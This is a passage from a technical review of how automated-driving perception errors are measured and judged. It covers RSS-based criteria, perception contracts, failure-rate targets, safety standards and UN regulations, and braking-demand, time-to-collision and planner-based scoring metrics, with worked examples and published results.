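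The unit of measurement can also make a dangerous error look small. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and a car stands still 150 m ahead. The ego vehicle must start braking at 3 m/s² if that car is in its lane, but it doesn't need to brake hard if the car is on the side of the road. A sideways error of 5 m, only 3.3% of the distance, can confuse the two cases. An error of 5 m along the road would change the necessary braking by about 0.1 m/s². The researchers therefore measure sideways position in lane widths, and distance along the lane as a percentage.

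RSS classifies one moment at a time, and in 2021 Hoss and colleagues knew of no extension to several time steps and no demonstration on real data. *The missing link* (2021) describes errors over time using "misperception patterns", such as all drives in which the module misses an object within 20 m of the ego vehicle in at least 30% of the recorded states. A safety argument can then focus on the hazardous patterns.

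### One pedestrian, two tests

Ghosts and misses are yes-or-no categories. Salay and colleagues developed a graded measure, "incurred severity", which Hoss and colleagues describe as the difference between two worst cases. In symbols,

$$IS = W(\pi(\hat s),\, s) - W(\pi(s),\, s)$$

where $s$ is the true scene, $\hat s$ the object list, $\pi$ the planner's rule for choosing an action, and $W$ the worst harm that an action could cause in the true scene.

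Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s along a residential street, with a pedestrian at the kerb ahead. The planner passes pedestrians at 5 m/s, because they may step out without warning, and cyclists at 10 m/s, because it predicts that they will keep to their path. The perception module classifies the pedestrian as a cyclist. In the worst case, the pedestrian steps out when the vehicle is 8 m away.

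With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle at 5 m/s stops within 5 m. At 10 m/s it needs 13 m, so it hits the pedestrian at 8 m/s (29 km/h). If the tester uses impact speed as a simple measure of harm, the worst case is zero with the correct label and 8 m/s with the wrong one, so the incurred severity is 8 m/s.

To calculate it, the tester must know how the planner chooses its actions, which the planner's developer may not disclose. In *PURSS* (2020), Salay and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming only that the planner obeys the RSS rules. For any scene, those rules define a set of safe actions, $A$. The module passes if every action that is safe according to the object list is also safe according to the reference data:

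$$A(\hat s) \subseteq A(s)$$

For the pedestrian, the safe passing speeds are those up to 7.2 m/s, from which the vehicle can stop within 8 m. If the rules allow up to 10 m/s past a cyclist, a module that lists the pedestrian as a cyclist fails, because the vehicle would be allowed to pass at speeds between 7.2 and 10 m/s, which are unsafe according to the reference data.

The two tests can give different results. If the planner drives past everyone at 5 m/s, the wrong label does not change its action and the incurred severity is zero. The module still fails the set test, because a different planner that obeys the same rules might drive faster. The set test is therefore stricter, but its result holds for any planner that obeys the rules.

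The criterion can also miss errors that make the car too cautious. If the module lists a cyclist as a pedestrian, the rules permit only speeds up to 7.2 m/s. Those speeds are also safe past a cyclist, so the module passes. For the same reason, the module can also pass when it reports a phantom object that leaves hard braking as the only option, if the rules class hard braking as safe. A tester who uses this criterion also needs a separate limit on phantom objects.

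Salay and colleagues also extend the set test to modules that report their uncertainty. If a module places a pedestrian between 29 and 31 m away with 95% confidence, an action counts as safe only if it is safe for every position in that interval. The probability that the action is safe is then at least 95%, provided the module's confidence is accurate. Testers can check this by comparing the module's confidence with how often it is right. If a pedestrian is present in only 70% of the cases to which the module assigns 80 to 90% confidence, the module is overconfident.

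The same approach works when an object's class is uncertain. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) describes controllers that choose only actions allowed in every state they cannot rule out. If someone might be either a pedestrian or a cyclist, such a controller would stay below 7.2 m/s. Weast likewise suggests planning for the reasonable worst case while an object's classification keeps changing, as it did in Tempe.

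The evidence for these measures is limited. According to Hoss and colleagues, the case study of incurred severity covered only classification errors. Calculating risk from severity would also require data on how often each kind of scene occurs.

### Testing perception against a contract

A contract between the perception and planning teams could remove the planner from the test. The contract specifies which perception errors the planner must tolerate. The planning team proves that the vehicle stays safe as long as the errors remain within those limits, and the perception team tests only whether they do.

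For the stopped car, the contract might require the module to report the car from 60 m onwards, with the distance accurate to within 10%. The planner divides each reported distance by 1.1, so it never overestimates the gap. If the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the module reports 54 m when the car is 60 m away, the planner uses 49 m and brakes at 5.1 m/s², which is within the 6 m/s² available. If the module reports 66 m instead, the planner uses 60 m and brakes at 4 m/s². The vehicle stops in time in both cases, and the perception team only has to compare reported and true distances in its recordings.

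Mobileye bases this division of labour on a difference between planning and sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that recordings cannot validate a planner because other drivers react to what the vehicle does. Road tests would have to start again after every change to the planner's code. A simulator doesn't solve the problem either, because it may predict the accident rate correctly for one planner but not for another. For instance, it may not include how human drivers react when a new planner confuses them with an odd manoeuvre. The researchers therefore want to prove mathematically that the planner follows RSS.

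Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that sensing depends much less on how the vehicle drives. A stopped car reflects laser pulses the same way whichever planner controls the vehicle. Engineers can therefore record many human drivers, obtain reference data once, and run each major update of the perception software on the same recordings. The researchers concede that the vehicle's actions slightly change what its sensors record, and propose to correct for this by artificially varying the recorded data.

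The result of a contract test also stays valid for every planner that tolerates the same errors. By contrast, Hoss and colleagues note that a metric that depends on simulations with a particular planner needs recomputing after even a minor update to that planner.

For the planning half of this programme, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, to prove that cars following the RSS rules for distance along the road do not collide. The method also extends the proof from the mathematical model to executable code.

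*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) formally defines a perception contract as assigning to each true state of the vehicle a set of values that the perception module may report. The module's actual reports must fall within these sets under the stated conditions, and the vehicle must stay within a safe region whichever of the permitted values it receives. Earlier work built such contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

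A vehicle can also account for perception error while it is moving. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a model that takes a perception module's estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. A quadcopter landed safely on a pad when its controller accounted for every value in the set, while a baseline controller that did not use the set failed.

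### What a contract can leave out

The proof for the planner applies only when the module complies. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of automated aircraft landing, acknowledges that real perception software is unlikely to comply perfectly. Its method uses sampled positions and environments to estimate how often the software complies. If the estimate is 99%, the proof does not cover the remaining 1% of cases, and the rate may be lower in weather that the sample did not include.

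A contract may also omit the error that matters. If a contract in Tempe had limited only position errors, the software might have met it in every frame while its changing class labels kept erasing the pedestrian's tracking history. Engineers would have needed to think of adding a clause on stable labels before the crash. Errors are easier to anticipate in the lane-keeping and landing demonstrations, where the software reports only a few quantities, than in city traffic, where an object list can go wrong in many more ways.

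Errors that occur together cause a related problem. If a module violates the contract in 1% of frames, the violations may be isolated or may occur in one ten-second stretch every 17 minutes. A proof that assumes isolated errors would not cover that stretch. The contract must limit how long an error lasts and which errors may coincide, and each limit makes both the proof and the test harder.

Updates to the planner can also invalidate a contract. If the planning team raises the vehicle's speed from 20 to 25 m/s, even a perfectly accurate report at 60 m would require braking at 6.6 m/s², more than the 6 m/s² available. The contract must now begin at 65 m or more. The perception team's earlier pass no longer counts, but the team can check its existing recordings against the new limit without driving again.

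Engineers can protect the proof with generous margins, but these limit how the vehicle can drive. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* found that allowing for worst-case conditions may severely restrict what an RSS vehicle is permitted to do, and that in some situations safety cannot be guaranteed. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) object that separate specifications for perception and planning leave the safety of the whole system unclear. They instead calculate a safety distance directly from the uncertainty in perception, and limit the probability that this distance is shorter than the vehicle needs.

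Contract tests are still useful despite these objections. A module that breaks a well-founded contract has failed, and the perception team can find this out with little effort after every update. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it also depends on the contract being complete and the planner still satisfying the proof.

### Failure-rate budgets

In addition to a pass criterion for a single scene, developers set a failure-rate budget, the maximum number of times the module may fail that criterion per hour of driving. Two figures recur in the literature on perception, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and 10⁷ hours between failures, but they measure different things.

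Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the fatality rate of human driving at one per million hours and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which gives a target of 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour. They later apply the same number to accidents that the automated vehicle causes, and then to safety-critical sensing mistakes. Each step makes the target stricter, because most accidents kill nobody and some sensing mistakes do not cause an accident.

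Weast starts from injury accidents, which a human driver causes about once in 50,000 hours. An automated vehicle with one accident per million hours would be 20 times better, but a fleet of a million such vehicles would still have an accident every hour. Weast therefore considers a target of 10⁷ hours between failures, counting only sensing failures that prevent the vehicle from complying with RSS. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) gives a similar figure of 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours for the whole vehicle, but counts collisions instead.

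| Target | What counts as a failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (10⁹ hours between failures) | a fatality, an accident the vehicle causes, or a safety-critical sensing mistake, depending on the passage | Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues |
| 10⁷ hours between failures | a sensing failure that breaks compliance with RSS | Weast |
| 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours between failures | a collision | *MTBF Model for AVs* |

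The difference matters when a company derives a perception target from a vehicle target. *MTBF Model for AVs* links the rate of safety-critical perception errors to the rate of collisions through "masking", which occurs when the traffic situation or another component prevents an error from causing a collision. If one in ten of these errors leads to a collision, a goal of 10⁷ hours between collisions allows one error every 10⁶ hours. If the company overestimates masking, its perception target will be too lenient.

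Masking also varies with the situation. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models vehicles at junctions and sets a separate probability of overlooking a hazard for each of four hazardous states, which differ in braking. A single average failure rate for perception would not show these differences.

The perception module can account for only part of the vehicle's allowed failure rate. Hoss and colleagues describe an approval criterion by Berk that requires the failure rates of perception, planning and actuation together to stay below the target for the vehicle.

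Even the lenient figures imply more test driving than most companies could manage, so the Mobileye papers divide the budget among independent sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three subsystems that each judge whether a situation is dangerous, with the majority deciding. At least two must then make the same mistake at once. If each has a probability of at most $p$ of a miss, and the same for a ghost, the probability that the majority makes either mistake is at most

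$$6\,c\,p^2$$

The factor $c$ measures how much the subsystems tend to fail together, and equals 1 if their failures are independent. With $p$ = 10⁻⁵ per hour and $c$ = 1, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, just below the target of 10⁻⁹. Engineers would then need to test each subsystem only to a failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Weast applies the same reasoning to two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. If each fails independently once in 10⁴ hours, both fail together once in 10⁸ hours.

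If $c$ is 100, the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is 60 times the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that sensors fail differently: bad weather may make a camera miss an object, while lidar detects an object that isn't there because particles in the air reflect its light. That is plausible for fog, but thick smoke or an unusual obstacle might make several sensors miss the same object. Engineers can't measure $c$ in the smaller dataset, because two subsystems that each fail once in 100,000 hours would almost never fail together in it. They must justify independence by other means, such as the physics of the sensors and separate development of their software.

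### What the standards and the UN rules require

Standards require manufacturers to set such criteria but largely leave the choice to them. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its abilities are insufficient, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a component can create a hazard of the kind ISO 21448 covers even if ISO 26262 assigns it no special safety level.

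The 2019 version of ISO 21448 addressed driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise, and the 2022 edition extends to all levels of driving automation. It requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, set validation targets, and look for known and unknown scenarios in which the system's limitations could cause harm. For perception, manufacturers therefore need evidence about the conditions that trigger errors and the hazards that result. The standard does not set a detection range or a maximum rate of missed objects.

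ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers must derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's, show that their training and test data are suitable, and support the result with a safety argument and monitoring after release. The standard applies directly to learned perception, but manufacturers choose the metrics and pass marks.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires the manufacturer to present a safety case containing its arguments and evidence. The draft that Hoss and colleagues reviewed allowed "other relevant metrics" besides the rates of missed and phantom objects. A manufacturer could therefore add incurred severity or contract test results, and would have to explain why they support the claim.

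The United Nations adopted its first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The regulations consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and the other text is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can incorporate into their own rules. A country that decides not to incorporate the technical regulation must tell the UN forum why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

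Both texts require the automated system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must have a safety management system and submit a safety case to an authority or assessor. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also lists virtual, track and real-world testing, including checks on the simulators, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

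The UN's approach sets no universal pass mark for perception. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer has to translate the standard of a careful driver into requirements for its perception module, such as a detection range at each speed, and justify them.

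Even the standard of a careful driver is open to interpretation. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply that level of safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or judge its behaviour directly. The wider guidance on evidence was still a draft when the UN adopted the regulations, and a revised version was due in September.

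## Scoring recorded errors by the braking or steering they would demand

Kaul and colleagues counted more than 36,000 phantom cars and more than 3,000 missed real ones in one perception system's output on the nuScenes validation set, which contains 50 minutes of driving. That is too many errors to check by hand, so they rank them by how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer to avoid the phantom or missed object. The method needs a recording and reference data but no planner, so a perception team can use it on its own.

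A program matches the object list to the reference data and keeps the missed and phantom objects. It discards those that could not collide with the ego vehicle in the next five seconds. It then computes the braking that would avoid each remaining object in every frame and combines these values into one score per object.

### The braking formula

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at speed $v$, and an object at distance $R$ ahead moves in the same direction at a lower speed $u$. The gap closes at $\Delta v = v - u$. During the delay $t_{\text{react}}$ before the brakes act, it shrinks by $\Delta v\,t_{\text{react}}$. Braking at a constant rate $a$ then takes $\Delta v / a$ seconds to bring the closing speed to zero. Over that time the closing speed averages $\Delta v / 2$, so the gap shrinks by another $\Delta v^2 / 2a$. The gentlest braking that avoids a collision uses up exactly the gap that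 was left after the delay:

$$\frac{\Delta v^2}{2a} = R - \Delta v\,t_{\text{react}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\,t_{\text{react}})}$$

For a stationary object, $\Delta v$ equals $v$, which gives the formula in the first section. At 15 m/s with a delay of 0.3 s, the vehicle must brake at 2.0 m/s² if the object is 60 m away and at 5.5 m/s² if it is 25 m away. At 15 m, the required braking is 10.7 m/s², which exceeds the emergency braking limit of 10 m/s², so the program records it as 10.

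These figures are slightly too low, because $R$ is the distance to the object's centre and the ego vehicle would hit the object's rear bumper first. For a car 4.5 m long, the demand at 25 m rises from 5.5 to at least 6.2 m/s².

For missed objects, the program also estimates acceleration from the reference data. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and the module misses a car 10 m ahead that is travelling at 15 m/s. If that car holds its speed, the ego vehicle must brake at 1.5 m/s². If that car is braking at 2 m/s², the ego vehicle must brake at 3.9 m/s². The program assumes that phantoms move at constant speed, because an object that does not exist has no acceleration to estimate.

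### Peak braking and accumulated speed loss

Kaul and colleagues score a missed object by the maximum deceleration rate, which is the hardest braking the object would require in any frame. The later the module reports a stopped car, the harder the vehicle must brake, and an average over the missed frames would hide the hardest braking required.

A phantom is harmful because it makes the vehicle slow down unnecessarily, and the vehicle loses more speed the longer the phantom lasts. Its score, the "false speed reduction", is the average braking demand multiplied by the phantom's duration. In one nuScenes scene, a phantom that required braking of 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while another that required 6.4 m/s² for a second and a half scored 9.5 m/s. This ranking suits a study of unnecessary braking, but the short, hard braking would probably be more dangerous for a driver following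 closely behind.

The score is an accumulated demand, so it can far exceed any speed the vehicle could lose. The worst phantom in the study scored 200 m/s, equivalent to 20 seconds of braking at the 10 m/s² limit, although a car travelling at 15 m/s would stop in 1.5 seconds at that rate. The total keeps growing because the recorded car never reacted to the phantom, so each new frame repeats the demand as if the car had not yet braked. The program also averages the demand over only the frames that require braking, then multiplies that average by the phantom's whole lifetime. A phantom that lasts ten seconds but demands 3 m/s² for only one second therefore scores 30 m/s instead of 3 m/s.

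### What steering adds

Sometimes a driver can avoid an object with a small swerve when braking would have to be violent. The third score, lateral evasion acceleration, measures this. To pass a car of its own width, 1.8 m, with a margin of 0.5 m, the ego vehicle needs 2.3 m between the two centre lines. If it must move sideways by $\Delta y$ in the time $T$ that remains after the delay, the constant sideways acceleration is

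$$a_\perp = \frac{2\,\Delta y}{T^2}$$

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and a stopped car is 30 m ahead. The collision is about 2 s away, and $T$ is 1.7 s. If the car is directly ahead, steering around it requires a lateral acceleration of 1.6 m/s², while braking requires a deceleration of 4.4 m/s². If the car is 1 m to one side, the ego vehicle needs to move only 1.3 m sideways, which requires 0.9 m/s². The program computes the lateral acceleration needed to pass on each side and keeps the smaller value.

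An error with a low steering score can still be dangerous. In the same nuScenes scene, a system missed a car in the ego vehicle's own lane for 19 seconds. The braking demand reached the limit, but the steering score was only about 0.5 m/s². The steering calculation does not check whether the next lane was free. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) reject a related steering measure in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* because there is often no room to steer, and establishing whether there is room is complicated.

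### Results on two datasets

Kaul and colleagues scored the errors of three systems on two public driving datasets, nuScenes, which has two annotated frames per second, and Argoverse 2, which has ten. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar, and BEVFusion adds cameras. Across both datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for concern. On nuScenes, 70% to 84% of missed objects required less than 2 m/s², which is comfortable braking, and 76% to 93% of phantoms scored less than 1 m/s.

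For cars, the totals were as follows.

| Dataset | Measure | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | phantoms | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| nuScenes | total false speed reduction (m/s) | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |
| nuScenes | missed cars | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| nuScenes | sum of peak braking demands (m/s²) | 7,550 | 8,247 | 9,766 |
| Argoverse 2 | phantoms | 56,614 | 108,054 | 7,490 |
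| Argoverse 2 | total false speed reduction (m/s) | 5,315 | 12,025 | 1,780 |
| Argoverse 2 | missed cars | 9,074 | 8,162 | 8,617 |
| Argoverse 2 | sum of peak braking demands (m/s²) | 21,214 | 16,419 | 19,261 |

On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint but about 50% more unnecessary braking, because its phantoms lasted longer. A team that only counted phantoms would have preferred the system with more unnecessary braking.

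On Argoverse 2 the order reverses, and CenterPoint's total is more than twice AB3DMOT's. AB3DMOT's sum of peak braking demands also goes from the lowest to the highest. Kaul and colleagues attribute the lower phantom scores on Argoverse 2 to different scenes and to the many short-lived phantoms that appear at ten frames per second. Only BEVFusion's lead on phantoms holds on both datasets. A ranking from one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how two systems would compare on another company's roads.

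The systems also ran at the same confidence cut-off, 0.1, which affects each differently. On nuScenes, BEVFusion found 60% of cars and AB3DMOT 70%. The cut-off may explain some of BEVFusion's advantage on phantoms and some of its disadvantage on missed cars. Comparing the systems at the same recall would be fairer.

The sums of peak demands can also mislead, since ten missed cars at 1 m/s² add up to the same total as one at 10 m/s². The mean and maximum are no more helpful, because the mean demand per missed car was between 2.0 and 2.5 m/s² for every system and the worst case always reached the limit. A team has to sort the individual scores to find dangerous errors.

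### Errors that only look dangerous

The braking formula uses distance along the road but not across it. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s and the module misses an oncoming car 50 m away at the same speed. The closing speed is 30 m/s and the formula gives a required braking of 11 m/s², even if the car is in its own lane and will pass harmlessly. The collision filter is supposed to remove such cases.

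The main filter assumes that any vehicle might brake at 3 m/s², speed up at 2 m/s² or swerve at 2 m/s². It draws an ellipse around each vehicle's predicted position and keeps the error if the two ellipses touch within five seconds. The ellipses grow with time, from 1.9 m on each side of the centre after one second to 26 m after five, so two cars on parallel paths 50 m apart count as a possible collision. The filter kept 98% of missed-object tracks on nuScenes, where a track is the whole series of frames in which the module misses one object.

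Kaul and colleagues also tried a filter that predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether their outlines overlap. It admitted 2%. Across the three systems, the number of missed cars and trucks that required at least 4 m/s² fell from 2,946 to 47. The choice of filter thus affects this count far more than the choice of perception system. The wide filter wrongly keeps cars on the far side of the road, while the narrow one misses any collision that would follow from a change of course, such as an oncoming driver turning left.

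Most of the 2,946 look like false alarms. About 90% of the missed cars in this group stayed at least 1.75 m to the side of the ego vehicle's path, and the median sideways distance was more than 20 m. Kaul and colleagues argue that comparisons between systems remain informative because every system goes through the same filter. That holds only if irrelevant errors are spread evenly across systems. A system that is unusually poor at detecting oncoming traffic behind a barrier would get a bad score for errors that don't matter.

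A filter that used map data on lanes and barriers would remove many of these cases, and it could replace either filter without changing the formulas. Until such a filter is added, the scores suit a team that wants a short list of errors to examine by hand or replay in simulation. Kaul and colleagues advise against using the scores to certify that a system is safe.

### Time-to-collision and its relatives

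An older and simpler way to rank errors is time-to-collision (TTC), the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. It dates from 1972, and *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) catalogues it with many other measures of danger in traffic. Putting it into the braking formula shows what it leaves out:

$$a = \frac{\Delta v}{2\,(TTC - t_{\text{react}})}$$

A vehicle 4 s from collision must brake at 1.4 m/s² if the closing speed is 10 m/s, and at 4.1 m/s² if it is 30 m/s. A threshold on time to collision (TTC) treats the two cases alike. Kaul and colleagues computed a peak demand above 3 m/s² for 3,237 missed-object tracks, and 32% of these had a TTC above 4 s, the most lenient threshold in common use. The wide filter inflates the number of such tracks, but the two measures still rank missed objects quite differently under the narrow filter.

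Both measures fail when the ego vehicle closely follows a car at the same speed. The gap is not closing, so TTC is infinite, and the braking demand is zero unless the car in front is slowing down. If the module misses a car 5 m ahead while both vehicles travel at 20 m/s, the error gets the lowest possible score, although the ego vehicle could not stop in time if that car braked hard. The RSS safe distance catches this case because it allows for sudden braking by the car in front. In their review, Gamerdinger and colleagues therefore recommend combining a time-based measure with a distance-based one and treating an object as critical if either flags it. They also apply each measure from the other vehicle's perspective to include cars approaching from behind.

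*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) compares such measures on 5.46 million labelled objects from DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated crashes and near-crashes. Of the objects TTC flagged as critical, 99% were critical, but it found only 8% of all critical objects and 3% of critical pedestrians. Pedestrians are harder because they can stop or turn at once, so a prediction from their current speed and direction soon goes wrong. RSS found 24% of all critical objects. A random forest, a standard machine-learning classifier, found 94%, and 93% of the objects it flagged were critical.

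These results depend on how the dataset defines "critical". Its labels came from rules, some of which used TTC and RSS themselves, while others checked whether an object could reach the ego vehicle's path. The random forest learned to reproduce these rules, and the researchers chose its decision threshold on the test data. The comparison is good evidence that TTC alone misses most objects that a cautious rule would include, but it does not show that the classifier can predict real accidents.

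### Adding injuries and lanes

A braking demand does not measure who would get hurt. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) score each missed object by multiplying its criticality, from 0 to 1, by the severity of a collision with it. For vehicles, criticality depends on time to collision (TTC), on how soon and how closely the two vehicles will pass, and on traffic behind. A TTC of 1 s gives a value near 1, 2.5 s gives 0.5 and 4 s gives almost 0. Anyone on foot within about 5 or 6 m has a criticality of 1.

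The severity estimates come from statistics of real accidents. In the pedestrian model, the probability that a 40-year-old is seriously injured rises from about 34% at 30 km/h to about 80% at 50 km/h. A missed pedestrian therefore counts as more severe than a missed car at the same distance and speed.

The object score gives the worst error a weight of 16 and the second worst a weight of 4. Suppose a module detects nine objects with a criticality of 0.2 each and misses one with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9. Its recall is 0.90, but its safety score is 0.22, where 1 is best. With equal weights, the safety score would be 0.68.

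EPSM then combines this score with one for lane detection, so that the worse of the two dominates. If the module misplaces the lane boundary and also misses a car inside the wrongly drawn lane, the score drops further. Separate tests of lane and object detection would not reveal this combination.

In tests on 159 simulated crashes, the F1 score for objects, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.97, while the combined safety score averaged 0.55. In one crash, the module missed a car approaching from the left. As the car came closer over 28 frames, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The errors came from statistical sensor models that the researchers could adjust to produce dangerous misses, so the averages don't describe any real detector.

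EPSM suits a team that has to weigh injuries to different road users or test lane and object perception together. It is a poor choice for studying unnecessary braking, because its object score has no term for phantom objects.

### Penalising objects reported too far away

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), by Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues at TIER IV, a Japanese developer of automated driving software, keeps average precision but changes which detections count as correct. Its "planning-aware average precision" ignores objects hidden behind others and measures distance to an object's nearest surface, because the vehicle would hit that surface first. If the module places the surface more than 0.5 m too far away, the object counts as missed. An equally large error towards the vehicle counts only as a position error, because the planner would stop early. The metric also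 compares the corners of the boxes instead of their centres, so it penalises a wrong heading more for a lorry than for a bicycle.

To check the metric, the researchers shifted the true positions of objects and ran a planner in the nuPlan simulator, which scores each drive from 0 to 1. With unshifted positions, the drive scored 0.928.

| Shift | mAP | Planning-aware mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
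| objects within 20 m, 0.6 m too near | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| objects within 20 m, 0.6 m too far | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| objects beyond 20 m, 0.6 m too near | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| objects beyond 20 m, 0.6 m too far | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

For nearby objects, the new metric separates the harmful shift from the harmless one, but ordinary mAP does not. Beyond 20 m, the new metric gives almost the same low score to a shift that barely affected the drive. Its margin is fixed at 0.5 m whatever the speed or distance, so it treats a half-metre shift at 45 m like one at 5 m. A shift of 0.4 m would have passed at either distance.

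Changing the metric also changes how real detectors rank. On nuScenes, BEVFusion has a higher mAP than CenterPoint (68.4 against 56.3) but a lower planning-aware mAP (26.0 against 36.9). Planning-aware mAP works best for comparing detectors in close, slow manoeuvres, where a difference of half a metre determines whether the vehicle touches something. It also needs no speed estimates, so a team can apply it to a detector that outputs only boxes.

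### Weighting objects by criticality

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, weight every object, whether the module finds, misses or invents it. The weight combines the object's present distance, the distance at which it will pass if nobody changes speed or direction, and the time until then. Each of the three gives a value

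$$\kappa_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{x_i^2}{X_i^2}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the distance or time and $X_i$ is a limit that the tester chooses. The object's criticality is

$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

so one high value is enough to make an object critical. With limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 s, a car that is 15 m away and will pass at 10 m in 4 s gets 0.75 three times, for a total of 0.98. If it is driving away, only its present distance counts and the total is 0.75. The car 5 m ahead at the same speed, which the braking formula scores at zero, gets 0.97. But cars that pass safely in the next lane also get values close to 1.

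The weights replace the simple counts in precision and recall. Recall becomes

$$R_S = \frac{\sum_{\text{found}} \kappa'}{\sum_{\text{found}} \kappa + \sum_{\text{missed}} \kappa}$$

where $\kappa'$ is the criticality computed from the object list and $\kappa$ from the reference data. This has an odd consequence. If the module finds a car with a true criticality of 0.5 but reports it closer, at 0.9, and misses another car with a criticality of 0.4, the weighted recall is 0.9/0.9, a perfect score. Using the true values in the numerator as well would remove the problem.

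Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes under 1,500 combinations of the three limits. Ranking the detectors by weighted score instead of average precision changed their order in 567 combinations with a matching distance of 0.5 m, and in 1,425 with 4 m. The differences in score were often tiny. At 4 m, the two best detectors had an average precision of 0.889 and 0.886, and under one set of limits their order reversed, with weighted scores of 0.926 and 0.929.

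A vehicle can also compute these weights from its own object list while driving. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) describes a detector that registered a bus with too little confidence to report it. Keeping every highly critical detection, however uncertain, restored the bus but also added so many nonexistent objects that the planned paths became worse on average.

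Criticality weighting suits a team that is choosing between detectors for a known setting and wants one score that covers both phantom and missed objects. A delivery robot and a motorway lorry need very different limits. The team should set its limits before it sees the results, because with 1,500 combinations to choose from, it could justify choosing any of several detectors.

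## Scoring recorded errors through a planner

Braking and steering scores do not account for the vehicle's intended path. If the module misses a stopped car 40 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, the braking formula gives a required deceleration of 5.9 m/s², even if the vehicle was about to take an exit before reaching that car. A planner-based metric takes the intended path into account. In this test, which is still open-loop, the tester runs a planner twice on the same recorded frame, first with the reference data and then with the object list, and scores the difference between the two plans.

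### Planning KL-divergence

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed planning KL-divergence (PKL) in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They first trained a neural network to predict where a human driver would go. The network receives a map of crossings, walkways and car parks, together with the boxes of all objects at five moments over the past two seconds. It returns a heat map for each quarter of a second over roughly the next four seconds. Each heat map divides the ground from 17 m behind the vehicle to 60 m in front into squares 0.3 m wide and gives the probability that the vehicle will be in each square.

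The network learned from about 1.2 million car trajectories in the nuScenes training set, including those of every annotated car as well as the recording vehicle. Adding the annotated cars improved the predictions more than any other change the researchers tried. On 4,135 unseen trajectories of the recording vehicle, the position predicted as most likely was on average 1.27 m from the true one.

To score a detector, the tester gives the network the reference boxes and then the detector's boxes, and compares the heat maps. The comparison uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

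$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability of square $i$ according to the reference data, and $Q_i$ its probability according to the object list. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. PKL adds up the divergences over the future time steps $\Delta$:

$$PKL = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\bigl(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \hat o)\bigr)$$

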